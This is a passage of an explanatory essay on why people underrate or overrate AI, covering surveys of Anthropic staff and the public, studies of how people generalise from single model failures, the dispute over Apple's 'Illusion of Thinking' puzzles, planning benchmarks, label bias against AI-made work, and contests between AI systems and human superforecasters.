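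The agreement about present abilities is a problem for the weak-model explanation. Most of the adults had presumably never used anything like Anthropic's internal agents, yet they did not rate current AI much lower than its staff did. They may have relied more on news reports than on their own experience. The question was also coarse. Someone who thinks AI barely matches a professional at a task would give the same answer as someone who thinks it is far better, because both believe it can already do the task. Using a strong model might change only how far ahead people think AI is.

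The way the survey handled uncertainty may have made the groups look more alike. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. If the same range applies to the Nobel question, the 39% who expected such a discovery would be 31% to 34% of all the adults asked. A similar adjustment would also lower the public's figures for the questions about current abilities. The adults had also chosen to join an online panel, so the survey missed people who do not use the internet.

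The difference in time saved fits the weak-model explanation better, because it comes from people's own use of AI. It also fits Karpathy's point about technical work. Many of Anthropic's staff write software, the task on which AI has improved most, while the adults who use AI at work have all kinds of jobs. Both groups could be reporting their savings correctly, but both could also be wrong, since they estimated rather than measured how long their tasks would have taken without AI.

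Disagreement about 2030 is harder to trace to weak models, because the two groups start from similar views of the present. Sacher and colleagues suggest that the groups have different experience of AI's capabilities. They note that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong in both groups, so the groups do not seem to have different theories of the labour market. Anthropic staff may have learned how fast AI improves by watching one model replace another, sometimes before release. But people who already expected fast progress were probably also more likely to apply for a job there. A single survey can't separate these two explanations, but researchers could do so by giving a random group several months with the best agents and then comparing their forecasts with those of people who had not used them.

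Anthropic has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI. It ran the staff poll and built the growth model, and most of its employees would gain if their forecasts came true. Its report says the staff's answers are not company forecasts. An outside firm collected the public's answers, and the authors include two university economists, though one, Anton Korinek, also advises Anthropic. The finding that the public already has a similar view of present AI benefits the company less than the staff's predictions do, so there is less reason to doubt it.

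Public expectations can also change while people keep using the same models. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between September 17 and 24, the growth implied by the median answers was almost the same, at 5.6%. But Park reports that the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Between the two surveys, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI could end humanity, which VandeHei and Allen say was viewed 142 million times on X. The survey can't show that the warning caused the rise, but the warning is a more obvious explanation than a sudden switch to better models.

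The use of weak models explains even less of the errors in the forecasting record. The AI Digest survey gave respondents recent scores for each benchmark, so they did not have to judge current systems from the models they used themselves. LEAP's panelists forecast a METR figure that anyone could look up, so those with free accounts started from the same number as those with the best agent. Using weak models could still have made their forecasts worse if disappointing experience made fast progress seem implausible.

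## Drawing general conclusions from single failures

People who use the best available model can still misjudge it if they interpret its failures as they would a person's. A model may do some hard tasks well and fail some easy ones. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) give the example of ChatGPT, which passed an MBA exam but could not count the *r*s in "strawberry", a pair of results that would make a teacher suspect a student of cheating on the exam.

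Failing an easy task is strong evidence against a person's competence because people acquire abilities in a rough order. Nearly everyone who can do calculus learned to add first, so someone who can't add almost certainly can't do calculus. Language models don't acquire abilities in that order. They also read text in chunks that are often longer than one letter, which makes it harder for them to count letters but not to explain a business plan. Failing an easy task is therefore weaker evidence against a model's competence.

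Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. If *C* is the claim that someone can do a hard task, then after they fail an easy one

P(*C* | fail) = P(fail | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(fail | *C*) P(*C*) + P(fail | not *C*) P(not *C*)]

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts with a 50% belief that a person can do the hard task, and that competent people fail the easy task 1% of the time while incompetent people fail it 20% of the time. One failure then cuts the observer's belief to about 5%. If competent models fail the easy task 10% of the time and incompetent models fail it 20% of the time, one failure cuts the same 50% belief only to about 33%.

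Several failures are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. With the same figures, three failures on unrelated easy tasks would reduce belief in the model to about 11%, but three failures on the same question may all have one cause. If a model has already done the hard task and somebody has checked the result, the observer's starting belief should be close to 100%, and failures on easy tasks should barely change it, though they are evidence about how often the model succeeds.

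### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these inferences. Their central concept, the human generalization function *b*(*x* | *x'*, *f*), is how strongly a person who has seen model *f* answer question *x'* believes it will answer another question, *x*, correctly. The person's belief before seeing that answer is *b*(*x* | *f*), and the difference between the two is how much the answer changed their mind.

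In the survey, people recruited online estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and then estimated the chance again. The survey produced 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects from law to logic. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would, and used its predictions to choose pairs as the survey went on.

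BERT's predictions for 10,000 random pairs of questions suggest that people change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances of 46% and 32%. In one pair, a right answer to a basic question about colour left people's expectations about a difficult chemistry question unchanged, while a wrong answer was likely to change them. A sensible person would judge a student the same way, and it isn't necessarily a mistake, since anyone who expects a right answer learns more from a wrong one. Whether it misleads people about a model depends on how closely the model's failures on easy questions correlate with its failures on hard ones.

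Vafa and colleagues also showed that people can get worse results from a better model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user may correctly restrict the weaker model to arithmetic, then see the stronger one solve a multivariable problem and trust it with all mathematics. If the questions are split equally among the three subjects, the stronger model is right two thirds of the time, while the weaker one, used only for arithmetic, is always right.

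To look for this effect in real models, they compared eight models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. The comparison depends on how harmful errors are. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, using a model is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). When the harm and the good are equal, the threshold is 50%, and GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. At a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

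That reversal is easy to overstate. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about answers that were in fact wrong. People would therefore have given GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%. With only 500 sampled pairs, the gap may be chance. The more robust result is that people were overconfident about the wrong answers of every model, weak or strong. Generalising from single answers can therefore make people overrate AI as easily as underrate it.

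Dreyfuss and Raux tested a specific explanation, which they call human projection. People, they propose, judge how difficult a task is for AI partly by how difficult it is for humans:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). They gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests to adults recruited online and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults averaged 67%. But ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest. For that model, a failure on an easy question was no worse a sign than a failure on a hard one.

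Other participants were then paid to predict these results, 222 of them for a randomly chosen person and 911 for ChatGPT. For each extra percentage point of people who got a question wrong, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of a correct answer by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. A question's difficulty for people barely predicted ChatGPT's results, so participants made only about half the adjustment they should have. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy question than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard question than an easy one.

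In a second experiment, projection led people to use AI too much. Participants assigned 60 questions to a person or to ChatGPT and saw whether each answer was right. People did better on the easy questions (78% against 66%) and ChatGPT did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy questions to the person and the hard ones to ChatGPT. When ChatGPT had a name and typed its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the instructions presented it as a black box, 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and Dreyfuss and Raux picked the questions to make overuse likely, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

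In a field experiment, projection made parents less likely to choose Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Current and expecting parents saw real examples of Dewey misunderstanding questions. The answers were equally useless, but some mistakes were more reasonable than others. A chatbot asked which car seat to buy, for instance, might explain where to install one, which is a more reasonable mistake than recommending baby food. After seeing reasonable mistakes, 49% of parents chose a link to Dewey over a link to articles, compared with 39% after seeing strange ones. Dewey answered most questions well, so parents who rejected it because of a strange mistake were judging it by how a confused person behaves.

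In an earlier experiment, reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants still expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related after watching it do well at some tasks and badly at others. They also tended to overestimate AI's ability relative to their own. Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, and the models were from 2024 or earlier. AI researchers know that abilities are uneven and may generalize less from one task to another, but none of the experiments tested them.

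### Selected failures and selected successes

The AI mistakes that people share are not a random sample. A model that makes one error in 1,000 answers makes about 1,000 errors in a million answers, and someone can post a screenshot of any of them. A model ten times as reliable still makes about 100, enough to fill a social media feed for weeks. A reader who sees 20 ridiculous answers therefore can't tell which of these models produced them, or whether the error rate is one in 100 or one in 10,000. The number of failures in circulation depends mostly on how many people want to share them, for amusement or to make a point.

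Selected successes mislead in the same way. A system that solves one open problem in every 1,000 it attempts will solve about 1,000 if it attempts a million, and a company can announce the best ten. Correct solutions show that the system can solve such problems, but a reader who expects it to solve the next one will usually be wrong. In both cases, readers need to know how many attempts the system made and whether someone chose the examples after seeing the results.

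People who work with AI every day have a different selection problem, because they notice what still goes wrong. Suppose a programmer gives a model 20 tasks a week and has to fix two of the results. A better model arrives, the programmer gives it 20 harder tasks, and two still need fixing. The programmer is as frustrated as before, although the model now does much more. Experts also notice subtle faults that a beginner would miss, and a model has to be fairly good before those become the main complaints. Someone who judges progress by the number of complaints could easily conclude that it has stalled. This plausibly explains why skilled users sometimes expect little further improvement, but testing it would require a study comparing their forecasts with a record of the tasks they delegated.

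Lin's taxonomy offers a way to diagnose such errors. It traces six misconceptions to four distinctions that people overlook: between a model's training and the finished product, between all the answers a model could give and one particular answer, between different kinds of memory, and between doing a task well and having aims of one's own. People overlook the second distinction when they treat a single brilliant answer as typical, or when they judge a model by a screenshot of one failure, since the model might answer correctly nine times out of ten, or under a different prompt.

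Lin finds similar mistakes in academic publishers' rules for authors. Two of them state that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking, as if a system either had this ability or lacked it. Lin would prefer that they name the task and ask how reliably a particular system does it under documented conditions. That question has an answer, which can change when a new model comes out.

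### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which documented failures of reasoning models far more carefully than any screenshot does. It tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of gradually increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

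Every model did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly every time but rarely the eight-disk version. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

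Some readers drew much wider conclusions. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, pointed out that AI had solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957 and that first-year students write programs to solve it. He inferred from this that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence seemed "truly remote". Willison thought the paper had received more attention than it deserved, partly because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

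The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. It made three main objections:

- A list of moves takes about ten tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens could not write out a solution for more than 12 or 13 disks. Some models stopped early and explained that the full list would be too long.
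- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The researchers had used such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. He had run too few trials for a reliable success rate.

The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke, that it was full of errors, and that he was surprised by how many people took it seriously. But its objection about impossible puzzles was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of pairs in River Crossing turned out to be a poor measure of difficulty. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat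 for four, which is fairly easy because one pair can ferry the others across in turn. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

The evidence for the objection about output limits is much weaker. Solving the puzzle with eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, far below any limit, and Lawsen himself noted that most models failed before nine disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also removed the need for long answers by asking for a few moves at a time, but Gemini still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

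In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and answered their critics. With eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40, long before they could run out of space. Most models had failed River Crossing at three pairs, well below the impossible sizes. A model that writes a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi may be writing it from memory, because the method is all over the internet. They compared this to a student using software in an exam on integration, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

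This last dispute is partly about what to measure. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model alone when products like ChatGPT give it tools for running code. With those tools, a model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing and running a program. The experiment measured only how long a model can carry out exact steps without help.

Accumulated small errors explain much of the collapse. A model that makes each move correctly 99.7% of the time will solve the puzzle with five disks in 91% of attempts, with eight disks in 46% and with ten disks in 5%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly labelled disks, so that they could not reproduce a memorised answer. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, but it fell along the curve that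 accumulating small errors would produce. This also helps to explain why supplying the method made no difference, since a model that can already apply the method does not need to be given it.

A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, however. At 99.7% accuracy per move, failed attempts at eight disks should go wrong at about move 110 on average, well after move 40, so models probably make more errors per move on larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its word choice, and its accuracy still collapsed. That rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model can make small errors without it.

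Later models did much better on planning puzzles. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a paper they updated in 2026, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, checked every plan automatically, and gave the models no tools. The results were:

| System | Tasks solved, of 360 | With all names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
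| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

One domain was Blocksworld, in which a planner restacks blocks, much like one of Apple's four puzzles. Some of its 45 tasks had hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34, and the best conventional program solved 29. Replacing the names, which tests whether a model relies on familiar words, reduced GPT-5's successes by a quarter but Gemini's by only 6%. Gemini recognised four of the renamed domains, but it also lost few tasks in the four it didn't recognise. The models needed far more computing power than the conventional programs, which solve many tasks in seconds on one processor.

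*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two conventional planners on 48 complex Blocksworld problems. GPT-5.2 solved all 48, while the planners solved 22 and 13. The researchers had picked problems that would strain conventional planners and stopped each attempt after five minutes, so the comparison favours the model. But even without the comparison, solving all 48 clearly shows that the model can plan.

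The Apple experiment therefore revealed a real weakness, but it gave little support to the conclusions that many people drew from it. Models in 2025 did lose track of long sequences of exact moves, and this weakness had not disappeared by January 2026. But anyone who inferred that such models could never produce a long, correct plan was soon proved wrong. GPT-5 came out two months after the Apple paper, and Corrêa and colleagues report that one of its valid plans had 1,729 steps. Marcus' forecast about AGI is harder to judge, because AGI as he conceives it must be as reliable as a conventional computer.

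### Costly and unpredictable errors

Reliability is also the strongest part of Marcus' case. He concedes that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes. He wouldn't entrust infrastructure to a system that sometimes makes basic arithmetic mistakes. This objection applies even to models that can solve very hard problems. If a wrong answer costs 99 times as much as a right one earns, a model that is right 98% of the time loses money on average, even if it can also prove theorems.

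Unpredictable errors are harder to work around than predictable ones. Suppose two systems each process 98% of a company's invoices correctly. One fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, so the company can give those to an employee and leave the rest to the system. The other fails on invoices that look no different from the rest, so the company has to check everything or accept one bad invoice in 50. AI tends to be more like the second system because its abilities are uneven, so people can't use a task's difficulty to guess where a model will fail. Marcus warns that successes can be equally misleading, since a model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with four disks may seem to have a general method when it doesn't.

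A single strange failure is useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because it proves that the error rate is above zero and that some errors will be hard to foresee. Estimating the rate takes many more trials. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so it takes roughly 3,000 faultless trials to support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000. A hospital that has seen only 50 good results from a model can reasonably have a doctor check every answer, while accepting that the model can solve problems the hospital's doctors cannot.

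## Professional pride, fear and commercial interest

Even people trying hard to be right can make all the mistakes described so far, but many people who judge AI also have a stake in the answer. This can lead to motivated reasoning, which means demanding more proof of an unwelcome conclusion than of a welcome one. For example, a translator might reject a favourable study of AI because it covered only 50 texts, then accept an unfavourable study of the same size. Rejecting both may be too strict, but it applies the same standard to each.

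People may belittle AI because it threatens their profession or their idea of what makes them special, which could also explain some of the shifting standards described earlier. They may also resent giving credit to AI companies they dislike, or find the consequences of powerful AI too frightening to accept. Others benefit when AI looks impressive. Investors and sales staff make money, commentators gain status by spotting a revolution early, and groups that work on AI risk can raise funds more easily. Fear can lead people to underrate or overrate AI, since some frightened people look for reassurance and others for confirmation. Anyone can suggest a motive for almost any opinion about AI, but only an experiment or a record of past judgments can show whether that motive affected the opinion.

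### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists studied distrust of machines before language models existed. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments in which participants saw a statistical model make forecasts, a person make forecasts, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in the person when both made the same mistake.

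These participants gave up money by choosing the worse forecaster. Their choice looks irrational, but it isn't clearly motivated reasoning, because they may have assumed that a person would learn from a mistake and a formula would repeat it.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Members of the public followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing its errors, while Logg's participants had seen no errors. The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts followed the algorithm's advice less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result. Professional pride would explain this, but so would ordinary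 overconfidence.

### Identical work under different labels

Other experiments change only the stated author of a piece of work. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions as less relevant and less well worded when they were labelled as ChatGPT's work than when they were labelled as a human's. The effect was small, with average relevance ratings all between 5.64 and 6.00 out of 7. Yet the students rated questions that AI had actually written as slightly more relevant than those by a human medical educator.

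The label made a larger difference in *Human or machine?*, where participants scored and corrected translations. They gave texts labelled AI-made an average of 12.35 out of 15 and those labelled human-made 13.67, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. They also made about 18% more corrections to the texts with the AI label.

A lower score for the same work isn't always prejudice. When readers can't fully judge quality for themselves, they can reasonably use what they know about the author. Suppose that a reader's rating is

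*R* = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

where *s* is how good the work seems on reading, *m* is the average quality the reader expects from that kind of author, and *w* is the weight the reader gives to their own reading. Two labels on the same text should then produce a gap of (1 − *w*) times the difference in expected quality. If the translation raters gave their own reading a weight of 0.5, the gap of 1.32 points implies that they expected human translations to be 2.6 points better on average. At a weight of 0.8 they would have had to expect a difference of 6.6 points out of 15, which is hard to defend. For a proof that a computer has checked, *w* should be 1 on the question of correctness, so any gap there would be prejudice.

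Some label effects have little to do with ability. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which more than 3,000 participants trusted people less when those people disclosed using AI, because using it seemed less legitimate. Someone can disapprove of a colleague's use of AI and still think the AI did the job well. *Know Your Author* (2026) adds that people often treat effort as a sign of quality, so a story generated in seconds may seem worse than the same story written over weeks.

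An experiment on AI reviewers shows that reviewers can mark down work done by AI even when they have no professional pride at stake. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI systems review 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, varying only the statement of how AI had been used. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it described AI as a research agent that planned and ran the experiments under human review. None gave significantly lower ratings when AI had only helped with writing, code or research. The AI reviewers had no careers to protect, though they may have learned the prejudice from human writing.

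Experts have not consistently rated work lower when told that AI helped produce it. Leysen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues in which machine-learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one written by AI and one edited by AI. Experts who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and they chose the AI-edited version most often. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. The evidence that AI labels lower ratings comes mostly from general readers, so it may not apply to informed observers.

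Dislike of AI work can also hide what AI has done. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate for journal articles from early 2025, in which those whose wording pointed to AI use outnumbered those that admitted to it by roughly 40 to one. Some authors may have feared a penalty for disclosing it, though others probably thought minor help wasn't worth mentioning. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when pictures had no labels, people tended to credit the ones they liked to human artists, whether or not a human had made them. Someone who does this will remember AI mostly for its bad work, even without consciously wanting to belittle it.

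### Forecasters judging AI forecasters

Professional forecasters offer a good test of the pride explanation because AI now competes with them directly and both sides track their accuracy. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by FRI, collects probability estimates for events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Its "dataset" questions come from databases, such as records of share prices, and its "market" questions from prediction markets, according to Epoch AI.

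In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger called this gap modest and projected that AI would close it in late 2026. They contrasted two recent predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. The forecaster Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two.

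Then FRI put a similar question to LEAP, its expert panel. In the fifth wave of the survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, although in the XPT they had expected less AI progress than the experts did. If they had been defending their status, they should have given the latest date.

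The early dates that respondents gave for an AI win on ForecastBench are evidence against a simple story of threatened pride, but their explanations weaken that evidence. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many respondents who gave early dates also thought a win would mean little. They noted that the human score came from a single exercise in 2024, that many questions favoured fast access to data, and that developers kept entering new systems. One respondent wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." If each of 20 independent entries had a 5% chance of a lucky win, at least one would win 64% of the time. A proud forecaster could therefore predict defeat on the benchmark and still feel superior. But the objections have merit whatever the motive behind them, and the respondents made them before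 any AI system had won.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no named system had done before. The *p*-value for the difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the *p*-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Such results don't prove equality, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute also warned that the comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

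Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, while its own teams discuss and revise theirs. It also considered the questions too easy to answer from databases, giving the example of whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes FRI's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

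The copying objection also applies to the human forecasters. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the market price, and none had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. Market questions therefore give little evidence that either AI systems or human forecasters can improve on a good market price.

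Good Judgment also treated the same questions differently before and after AI did well on them. Early in 2026, it cited the superforecasters' lead on market questions, saying they were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system. In July, after an AI system had passed the superforecasters, it argued that many of the market questions were really dataset questions. Motivated reasoning can produce this kind of unequal treatment, but Good Judgment had already criticised the question mix when the superforecasters were ahead. It also proposed a new test that an AI system could pass, with continuous updates and questions chosen by real decision-makers.

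Metaculus' tournaments answer some of these objections because they use fresh human forecasts. In each, the ten best AI systems, or bots, face ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and combines each team's predictions, usually by taking the median. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

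| Season | Bot team's average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from the *p*-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) gives for that season in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. It is compatible with a modest lead for either side, but not with one as large as the professionals had in 2025. The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and in summer four did. The professionals also did better on 64% of the questions in spring, but when the bots won, they often won by larger margins. These tournaments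 don't settle Good Judgment's case for teamwork and long-range questions, because the tournament questions resolve within months and a median of separate forecasts may miss the benefits of discussion.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he concluded that they had come close. He had doubted that the models could produce new insights until they solved important open problems in mathematics. He also came to think that people often rely on judgment because they have no time for analysis, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. One system read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files to answer a single question.

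That record looks more like someone responding sensibly to evidence than a professional overcoming pride. De Neufville was sceptical when the professionals were beating Metaculus' bots by 20 points, and changed position after the gap had almost disappeared. De Neufville also discloses working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so a critic could suspect a motive for the new opinion as easily as for the old one.

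### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but it is right that the benchmark's human baseline dates from 2024. FRI, which runs the benchmark and benefits from attention to it, acknowledges the same problem. Readers can judge a checkable argument by its evidence, so knowing the motive behind it helps mainly when they have to take someone's word. Good Judgment says that in its client work it hasn't found AI to equal its superforecasters, but it gives no scores and admits that the sample is small. An AI startup's unpublished results deserve the same caution.

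The value of such testimony depends on what the person would have said if the facts were different. Suppose a salesperson would praise a product 95% of the time if it were good and 90% if it were bad. The salesperson's praise multiplies the odds that the product is good by only about 1.06. If a competitor would praise it 40% of the time if it were good and 5% if it were bad, the competitor's praise multiplies the odds by eight. Statements against someone's interest can therefore be strong evidence. One example is the report in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

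Each side can accuse the other of self-interest, so the accusation seldom settles anything. A sceptic can say that Anthropic's staff expect rapid progress because they own shares in the company, and the staff can reply that the sceptic is afraid of losing a job. Both may be right about the other's motives, but they would still disagree about AI.

The forecasting record gives another reason to doubt that pride explains most underrating. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. AI forecasters have no profession to defend, though they may have inherited errors that began with pride, because they learn from human writing and often start from human forecasts.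 Poor extrapolation is a simpler explanation for both groups' errors.

### Blind grading and bets

In blind grading, judges don't know who wrote a text, so a judge who dislikes AI can't mark it down for being AI-written. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives gave AI's plain-language versions of medical reports an average of 17.3 out of 20, compared with 15.0 for human versions. One expert, a sports scientist, also preferred the AI's versions, while a geriatrician's ratings showed no significant difference. Because the raters didn't know who had written what, neither pride nor enthusiasm for AI easily explains these scores.

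Blinding often works only partly, because AI writing has a recognisable style. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians who rated therapists' messages found no large differences in quality but guessed the source better than chance. In an older test, *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three surgeons preferred the human reviews and correctly identified 73% of the AI texts. They may have marked those texts down because they recognised them, or decided they were AI-written because they were worse. Yet all three thought a human had written the text by GPT-4, one of the strongest models in the test. Researchers could make recognition harder by having the same editor rewrite every text before grading.

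Personal taste has less influence on the grading of mathematical proofs. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymous answers, scoring correctness separately from exposition and citation. The best system solved nine problems, although a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition. Separate scores stop a grader's dislike of the writing from lowering the mark for the mathematics. However, the referees in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reviewed only AI solutions, so anonymity guarded against favouring one company over another but could not remove a general prejudice against AI.

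Bets can test beliefs about the future, when there is no finished work to grade blind. If critics say that an AI system has a 10% chance of passing a test by next year, they should be willing to sell a 20-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the system passes, since by their own estimate they would gain ten cents a ticket on average. If they refuse, they may not believe the 10%, though they may just dislike gambling. Betting can also make people lose money by exaggerating, since anyone who claims a 90% chance should be willing to pay up to 90 cents for the same ticket.

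Bets don't correct honest mistakes, and Steinhardt's forecasters still expected far too little progress on MATH even with prizes at stake. Small stakes may not outweigh a salary or a reputation, and some people bet for insurance, like a programmer who bets on rapid progress in case it eliminates their job. The two sides must also agree on how to settle the bet. Silver and Cowen could have bet on when AI would match the best human forecasters, but they would first have had to decide whether ForecastBench was a fair test.

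## When tests understate or overstate what AI can do

Blind grading and bets reduce the influence of prejudice, but neither helps when the test is faulty. An unbiased observer can still conclude from a low score that a model lacks an ability it has, or miss a weakness because of a high score. Some benchmarks produce both kinds of error.

### Scores that are too low

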